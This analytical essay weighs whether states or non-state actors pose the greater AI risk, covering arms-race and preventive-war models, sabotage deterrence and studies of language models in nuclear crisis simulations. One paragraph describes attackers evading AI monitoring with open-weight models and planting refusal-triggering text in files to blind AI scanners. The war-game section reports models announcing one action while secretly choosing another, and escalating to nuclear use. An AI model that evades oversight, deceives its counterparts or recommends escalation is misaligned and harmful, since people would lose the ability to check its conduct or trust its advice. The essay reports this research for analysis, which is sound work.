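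Criminals need victims who can pay, which gives them a reason to keep their attacks small. In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US east coast. As petrol stations ran dry, the gang said that it wanted money and didn't mean to create problems for society. Within about a week it said it was closing down. Criminals can still do great damage through carelessness, particularly when they use software that spreads or acts by itself.

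Terrorist groups vary more in their aims. Many want attention, recruits and political concessions, and indiscriminate mass killing could cost them their supporters. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to kill many more. AI matters most for such groups and loners if, as Amodei fears, it gives them skills that people with their motives have rarely had.

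### What holds them back

| Restraint | Governments | Criminals | Terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Strong if the victim can identify the attacker and is able to hit back | Weak, except from other criminals | Weakest against people willing to die |
| Law | Depends on independent courts at home; hard to enforce abroad | Strong at home, weak in a country that shelters them | Deters few, but lets police act against plots |
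| Public opinion | Strong at elections; autocrats fear unrest | Slight | Matters to groups that need supporters |
| Policing | Governments command their own police | The main restraint | The main restraint |
| AI suppliers' safeguards | A government can build, compel or download a model instead | Strong until an open-weight model catches up | The same, and many lack the skill to get round them |

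Policing is the biggest difference between governments and everyone else. Gang members risk prison, while officials who order a cyberattack are usually safe if they stay in their own country. Other countries can respond with force, but they often choose a milder response, as France did with Iran after the refrigeration attacks. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have even less to fear because they can veto its measures against them. Nuclear weapons make all-out attack very dangerous for the attacker, but they also help protect their owners from punishment for smaller attacks.

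Small actors depend more on what suppliers allow. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A criminal without a stolen account would have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

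State hackers also avoid AI suppliers. SiliconANGLE described suspected activity by a China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its instructions away from commercial monitoring. Some attackers have hidden requests about biological and nuclear weapons in malicious files, probably so that an AI security scanner's safeguards would make it refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code below.

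### Rulers who no longer need willing people

Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in 1989 to watch some 16 million people. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The security forces that had gathered to stop them held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

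Autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who serve them will tolerate, because police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Amodei argues that AI could remove this restraint. Armed drones that need no pilots could replace many soldiers, and AI that reads everyone's messages could replace informers. His main fear is that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks the same tools could also be used for conquest abroad.

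Secrets and illegal orders become riskier with every person involved. If a plot needs 100 officials and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 13%. With five officials, it is about 90%. Real plotters choose loyal people, and people copy one another, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

A sceptic can answer that cruel governments have rarely lacked helpers. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen Square protesters, and the government sent the army in without him. If willing people are easy to find, AI removes a restraint that was never very strong. Still, Leipzig shows that the restraint sometimes works, and it may work most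 often when a regime is close to falling.

An automated army would still depend on people to repair the drones, run the data centres and supply the electricity, and those people could strike or sabotage the machines. However, they would be easier to screen than soldiers because there would be fewer of them, and less likely to be horrified by what they see because they would work far from the victims.

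A ruler with an AI-run army faces a more serious difficulty, because whoever controls the software controls the army. Dictators have often divided their forces among rival commanders to prevent a coup, and a single AI system would undo that protection. A ruler could run several separate systems, but would then need several groups of trusted engineers. AI might therefore make a dictatorship harder to overthrow by popular uprising but easier to overthrow by insiders with access to the software. A takeover by those insiders would not necessarily make the population freer.

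Amodei argues that people could use their own AI to hide from surveillance or shoot down drones only if it were about as powerful as the AI used against them, and that ordinary citizens would not have such AI. Even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use it against its own people.

That reply makes the argument about repression stronger than the one about conquest. A conqueror has to defeat other armed states, some with nuclear weapons, while a government that represses its citizens usually faces unarmed people. China has already used AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Armies that need almost no people are still a forecast. In January 2026 Amodei himself said the drones in the war in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous.

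### Whether democracies are better restrained

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about. Democracies that are competitive in AI come next, followed by other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He considers each actor's access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. The United States is ahead of China in AI and military reach, so China's place at the top depends mainly on its record of repression. The ranking also suits Anthropic, which thinks it is important to supply the defence and intelligence agencies of democracies.

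Democracies have better restraints within their own borders, but these can be slow. US intelligence collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk for more than a decade after 2001. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked proof of it. A federal appeals court found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The press, the courts and Congress all acted as restraints in the end, but only after one insider had broken the law. If an AI system did the same job with a tenth of the staff, fewer people would be in a position to expose it.

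Old laws may also fail to cover what AI makes possible. Amodei thinks the US constitution would probably allow the government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until recently nobody could sort through so many recordings, but AI could now transcribe them and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

Democracies look much less restrained towards foreigners, who cannot vote in their elections, than towards their own citizens. They have often fought autocracies, though very rarely one another. In 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, Iran's prime minister, whom parliament had approved. Public opinion is most sensitive to a country's own casualties, so replacing soldiers with machines could make public opinion a weaker restraint on war.

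Autocrats also face restraints, though less reliable ones. China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, shortly after street protests in several cities, and dictators have to fear rivals within the ruling group. But their citizens usually have no lawful way to stop an abuse, and often no free press to report it. Democracy is therefore a good reason to expect less AI-driven repression at home, but a much weaker reason to expect restraint in spying, sabotage or war.

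### The historical record

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts deaths in organised violence, recorded roughly 129,000 battle-related deaths in 2024 in conflicts with a government on at least one side. That is about 17 times the 7,555 deaths from terrorism counted for the same year in the Global Terrorism Index, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

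States did not necessarily kill 17 times as many people as terrorists did, because rebels inflicted some of the deaths in the Uppsala figure and some attacks by armed groups probably appear in both counts. The comparison also leaves out ordinary criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that organised crime killed around 100,000 people a year between 2015 and 2021, about as many as armed conflict did. AI seems unlikely to add much to gang shootings, but comparing only wars with terrorism makes non-state actors look less deadly than they are.

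Conflicts involving governments already kill far more people than terrorism does, so the same percentage increase would add more deaths. If AI made these conflicts 10% deadlier, about 12,900 more people would die each year. Deaths from terrorism would have to rise by about 170% to add as many.

Weapons of mass destruction show a wider gap.

| Weapon | Use by states | Use by others |
|---|---|---|
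| Nuclear | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945; estimates of the dead by the end of that year run from about 110,000 to 210,000 | None |
| Chemical | Both sides in the First World War, with about 90,000 deaths; later Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds, and Syria | Aum Shinrikyo in Japan; Islamic State in Iraq and Syria |
| Biological | Japan in China in the 1930s and 1940s, with very uncertain estimates that reach into the hundreds of thousands | A religious commune in Oregon in 1984 (751 ill, none dead); the US anthrax letters of 2001 (5 dead) |

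The only country to have used nuclear weapons in war is a democracy, and both democracies and autocracies have used chemical weapons. The anthrax letters are weak evidence of what an individual can do alone. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so both the skill and the bacteria came from a state programme.

The record is good evidence that states have had greater means than non-state groups, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a lack of skill has kept some of the non-state figures low. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin still failed. An AI model that could find such a group's mistakes would make lack of skill less of a limit.

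The figures for states may also mislead. Eighty years without a war between great powers is a short period for judging the risk of an event that might happen once a century, and the Second World War killed more people than decades of conflicts in the Uppsala data. Death tolls also don't measure the kind of harm that worries Amodei most. A government that could identify every dissident early might hardly need to kill anyone, so its country could rank among the most peaceful in the world by that measure.

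## Whether AI rivalry leads to arms races and preventive war

If AI rivalry leads to arms races and preventive war, a government can do harm with AI without using it on anyone, because the harm comes from how other governments react. Most of the reasoning behind this premise comes from older work on why states arm and fight.

### When defence looks like a threat

The political scientist John Herz, who named the security dilemma in 1950, traced it to the lack of a world authority to protect states from one another. When one state arms, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motives, so they arm as well. All of them end up poorer and no safer.

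Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Building border fortresses causes little alarm because they can't be used to invade. Tanks can defend a border or cross it, so a neighbour who sees new tanks has to guess their purpose.

AI is more like the tank. In their paper for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors enforcing a treaty would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so the bank can fix them could also find flaws in a rival's air defences.

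Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Sarah Kreps points out that spies could count missiles, while advances in AI lie in datasets, code and private computer clusters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more hopeful about tracking hardware, because few firms make advanced chips and large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power. But he doubts that outside signs alone would reveal whether the computers are used for civilian or military work.

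It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. James Fearon guesses that it would favour defence on land, since attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance helps the side shooting at them. If he is right, Jervis's theory predicts a lot of suspicion and expensive arming, but less pressure to strike first. The balance between attack and defence could well be different for hacking and biological weapons.

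### Races that punish caution

Rivals can also endanger each other by hurrying. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus caution, wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals the team's level of caution. If the AI is unsafe, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

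A team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1. If a rival builds one first, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as disaster.

If every team knows the others' skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader's caution can be at most 0.2 divided by the enmity. With any more caution, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be fully cautious.

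More teams and more enmity generally increase the danger, while a larger role for skill reduces it. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger. If skills range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each team's caution is 1 ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. For two bitter enemies, with an enmity of 1, that gives a 50% chance of disaster. If the skills are public, the average lead is a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because teams that know the race is close take more risks.

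The model leaves out negotiation and attacks between teams. In it, caution always slows a team down, but a safety technique that makes an AI system more reliable, and so more useful, need not do so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets more than the other.

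In an invented example, two countries choose whether to accelerate their work on AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of 10 and the second gets 2. Each wins half the time if they go at the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone wins 90% of the time. An AGI built in haste does some damage to both countries, whichever of them built it.

| Choices | Result if the damage is 3 | Result if the damage is 5 |
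|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 6.5 for that country, 0.1 for the other | 4.7 for that country, −1.7 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 3 each | 1 each |

When the damage is 3, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 3 instead of the 6 it could have had. When the damage is 5, a country has reason to accelerate only if it doubts that its rival will keep to the baseline. This matches the main finding of Abraham and colleagues that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from haste exceeds the advantage of being first, although countries may race even then.

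The modeled countries also agree about how large the risks are, which real governments often do not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared risks that accumulate to the model, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI models, could create conditions for cooperation. Governments therefore have a reason to study the dangers jointly, since one that expects little damage has little reason to slow down.

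### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on a war's likely outcome should prefer a deal that reflects it. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep the promises it makes now.

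Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year, and both value a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now. Holding the territory forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. The winner of a war would keep the whole territory, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. If B has a 50% chance of winning today, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to B.

Suppose A is about to deploy an AI system that will cut B's chance of winning a war to 10% from next year on. War next year would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to A, so A will insist on at least 8 of the 10, leaving B at most 2. Even if A hands over everything the territory yields this year, peace gives B at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so B does better by attacking now.

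A would promise B more than that, because war now is also worth only 4 to A. But next year A would have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows it. Peace is possible only if B's later chance of winning stays above about 23%.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% over four years, by ten points a year, A can compensate B by letting it have the territory's yield in the early years. Peace can then be worth up to about 4.75 to B, more than the 4 it expects from war.

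### Whether real AI leads are large and sudden enough

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines how well this logic fits AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the paper's four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The example of A and B includes the first three but not the fourth, because A was certain to exploit its strength. Around 1900 Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, partly because few people in London expected the Americans to attack.

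Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI can expect to win more easily than a country without it. If they are right, the risk of attack comes from the leader, currently the United States, and not only from a frightened China.

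The closest precedent is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, though some prominent people wanted to threaten or use force. But it had few bombs at first and was tired of war, so this one case is only weak evidence.

Leads in AI have so far been short, as the three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model suggests. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubted that one state could turn such a small lead into a decisive one. A Lawfare article argues that "race" is the wrong word for competition in AI because it has no finish line.

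Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also expects any shift to be gradual. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that advanced AI will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Scientific discoveries need validation and new weapons need factories, so years may pass before a better model gives a country more power. This would be the four-year decline in the example rather than the sudden one.

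The main counterargument is that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. America's much larger share of the world's AI computing power would help it run more automated researchers. A short lead today is therefore weak evidence of how large the lead would be after research is automated. But a government would still have to turn better models into weapons, and that part of Mazarr's argument applies however fast the models improve.

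### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes the most developed case against AI causing a sudden shift in military power. A state could escape the threat of another country's nuclear weapons only by destroying them all in a first strike or building a nearly perfect defence. He thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

An attacker launching a first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Suppose the victim has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one warhead survives. Even if the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, that risk is still about 18%.

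Missile defence has similar problems, and the other side can respond with decoys, nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled in by ship. Fearon also argues that an attacker could not know how far to trust an AI system's estimate of success, because there would be no comparable past event to test it against.

He uses North Korea to show how little economic strength counts against a nuclear state. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of its enemies, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. In a war between great powers without nuclear weapons, the stronger side tends to win. Nuclear weapons make the contest more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over the one with better technology.

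The example of A and B supports much of this. If war costs each side more than about 2.1 instead of 1, B can accept peace even when it expects to have no chance of winning later, because A will still want to avoid the cost of fighting. But if AI lets A fight next year at no cost, peace offers B only this year's 1, and B attacks now unless war would cost it more than 4. A nuclear war would cost far more than most disputed territory is worth, but a covert attack on a few data centres might not.

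Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies to such claims that anyone free to imagine unlimited abilities can defeat any argument. His case is stronger on present evidence because he gives specific technical obstacles and cheap countermeasures, while theirs depends on inventions that nobody can describe yet.

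Still, if AI made existing nuclear forces look vulnerable, governments would probably build more weapons, hide them in new places or loosen control over their use. Fearon acknowledges the danger of such an arms race. Nuclear weapons also do little to protect the great majority of countries, which have none. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and a state with much better AI might think more conquests like that worth attempting.

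### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would start with covert means such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb data centres. The three authors think that states will be inclined to do this anyway, and that clear warnings and agreed limits would make it less dangerous.

The name MAIM recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur.

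Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined government. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) observes that a state that halts its AI project loses roughly as much as it would if a rival wrecked it, while a state that carries on has a chance that the sabotage will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Their answer is reasonable, but it implies that MAIM would do more to slow a rival than to stop it.

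Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, it acquires as many chips in the next twelve months as it already has. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the stock, new deliveries would restore the old total in about eleven months unless the attacker stopped them too. Mazarr adds that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons.

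Another weakness is that each side has to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for a threat. The second error could be common even with good spies. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a bid for dominance in any year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that had made no such bid.

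Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time for inspections and warnings.

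Frightened states might attack each other's data centres even without a doctrine that tells them to. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, a more resilient AI industry that could survive an attack. Mazarr also wants the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI.

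This disagreement reflects a security dilemma. A hardened data centre protects its owner from a mistaken attack but also lets the owner pursue supremacy without interference, and a rival cannot tell which the owner intends. Hardening seems the better choice if AI advances gradually, because it removes the temptation of an easy strike. If one country could leap far ahead in a few months, a hardened project would alarm rivals much more, and the case for leaving it exposed would be stronger.

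### Secrecy and belief

Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments that do not know what their rivals can do are likely to misjudge them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a series of crises between 1945 and 1962. She therefore suggests that fast but visible progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. Advanced AI might also help leaders foresee how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

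That seems to contradict the race model, in which teams become less careful when they know more about one another, but the two concern different dangers. A laboratory may be tempted to skip safety tests if it knows a rival is close behind. A state has one less reason to bomb a rival if it knows the rival has no secret weapon. Publishing safety test results and the size of data centres might reduce fear of a secret weapon without revealing exactly who is ahead.

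Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being willing to disclose their progress. She admits that a state that does so while its rival hides its own could lose out. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task, which would leave far less time to set up shared standards.

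Karl Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe. He argues that AI can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to attack and they also conclude that attacking is a good idea, given the likely consequences. A frightened government may have a motive but still decide against attacking. China's leaders, for example, might prefer to let American firms do the expensive research and then copy it, in which case sabotage would harm the work they hoped to exploit.

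Mazarr finds little sign so far that either government expects a sudden defeat. Most accounts of official Chinese thinking that he has seen describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This is evidence against an imminent preventive war, but beliefs can change quickly, and false ones can also lead to war. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not.

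Clark concludes from the work on preventive attack that the more seriously leaders take powerful AI, the more tempted they may be to use force. Telling them about it could therefore raise the risk of war. But keeping them ignorant would not be much safer, because they would fail to prepare for accidents and might panic if a rival suddenly demonstrated its abilities.

### What state control adds to a race between firms

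Private companies already race one another, even though governments don't run them. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting only a few days or weeks to examine them.

Racing is therefore not an argument against state control. The formula for teams that do not know one another's skill suggests that a government takeover could make accidents either more or less likely. If two national projects with an enmity of 1 replace six firms with an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 58% to 50%, because there are fewer competitors. If the firms' enmity was 0.2, the chance rises from 17% to 50%. The effect depends on how much more bitterly states compete than firms do, which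 nobody has measured.

States add both a motive and the means to fight. A company that falls behind in AI may lose customers and go bankrupt, but a government may fear conquest or overthrow, and it has missiles it could use to prevent them. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theoretic paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded that a race between states to superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

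But a government can fear a rival country's AI even when private firms own it. Brundage thinks AI could lead to preventive war whether its capabilities come from the public or the private sector, and companies own most of the American data centres that a saboteur would attack. Whether AI rivalry leads to arms races and preventive war therefore depends more on whether states are hostile than on who runs the AI.

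In one respect, state control probably worsens rivals' fear of a lasting disadvantage. A company usually wants to sell its best model widely, which gives other countries some access and a chance to catch up. A government that keeps the model for its army or restricts rivals' access to chips gives those rivals more reason to expect that they will stay behind. But governments can also negotiate limits and admit inspectors, which firms cannot do on their country's behalf. Rivals have the most reason to fear a secret national project aimed at supremacy, and the least to fear a government that buys the same models as everyone else.

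### Data centres under attack and a new task force

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes showed that a state will attack privately owned computing sites in wartime, and that large data centres are hard to hide and defend. They also harmed countries that only hosted the data centres.

The strikes are poor evidence for preventive war over AI. The war had begun for other reasons, and the buildings provided commercial computing to many customers, so destroying them would not have kept the United States from developing better models. Mueller had noted in 2025 that states might attack AI targets in a war about something else, such as Taiwan. The strikes do make such attacks easier to imagine, and Iran had little AI industry to lose if its enemies attacked similar targets in return. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about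 Russia for a similar reason, because a state with weak AI may turn to force if it can neither catch up with its rivals nor sabotage them.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a clear sign that the US government now treats very powerful AI as a matter for its security services. Security dilemmas usually begin with moves like this, which an American official could reasonably call a precaution and a Chinese analyst could just as reasonably see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

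The announcement does not show that the government has taken over any laboratory or is building its own superintelligence, and a task force could work on reducing dangers as easily as on winning a race. The announcement would support the premise about rivalry if it led Beijing to start a programme it would not otherwise have started. That would be hard to prove, because China was investing heavily in AI long before October.

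## AI in crisis decisions and on the battlefield

AI could make a crisis between armed states harder to contain, even if the crisis began over something unrelated to AI, such as an island or a border. Governments can use AI to advise leaders, help officers choose targets, or act without waiting for a human decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that, under a 2012 US Defense Department definition, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator has to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its actions.

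### Nuclear crises played by language models

Research on AI advice in crises began with war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had both language models and national-security experts play through a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

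In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other at much greater length. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology, and the other had a bigger army and a leader who took more risks. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

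In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could be different. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. The side that escalated further gained ground in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it more severe than the one the model chose, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

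At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, which make it look the most dangerous model in the last column. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

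GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75% of the games, partly because opponents expected it to keep backing down. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

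The rules account for some of this. If a side made a concession, it lost ground and got nothing in return, and deaths did not affect the result. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also warned that its opportunity might not come again. Escalation therefore made sense as a way to win. But the rules did not force that outcome, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

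### How much the answers depend on the question

A government is more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this simpler use in August. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

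In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

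These rates are lower than Payne's, but small risks accumulate over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of being nuclear use, about 27% of such games would include it. That is still far below Payne's 95%, so repetition explains only part of the difference. Payne's scoring rule and an opponent who retaliated probably explain much of the rest.

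The answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same model the same question could therefore get opposite advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

The models' choices also varied widely with the country they advised. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ, and a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

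Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers. The limited answer choices may have exaggerated that refusal. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

The language of the analysis can change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons and a launch in the last round guarantees victory. When the armed country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones.

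Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model was told to reason in. In the game that the armed country was already winning, telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. With reasoning in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, so the board game may overstate how willing models would be to launch with a real official. But any ministry that relies on safety tests done only in English should worry about the finding on language.

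### From games to governments

The experiments show how a few models behave in simulated crises, and newer models have since replaced most of them. The conclusion that AI will make real crises more dangerous also depends on whether leaders will listen to such models and whether human advisers would do better.

There is little evidence comparing AI models with human advisers. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne collected human answers, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people only in a scenario without nuclear options. Human advisers have given dangerous advice in the past. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an air attack and an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy chose a blockade instead. However, human advisers know that they and their families could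 die in a nuclear war, and Payne suggests that this fear may have helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

Governments have also promised to keep the final decision in human hands. The Arms Control Association lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea. The group found no agreed definitions and no active talks between the main nuclear powers on enforcing the principle.

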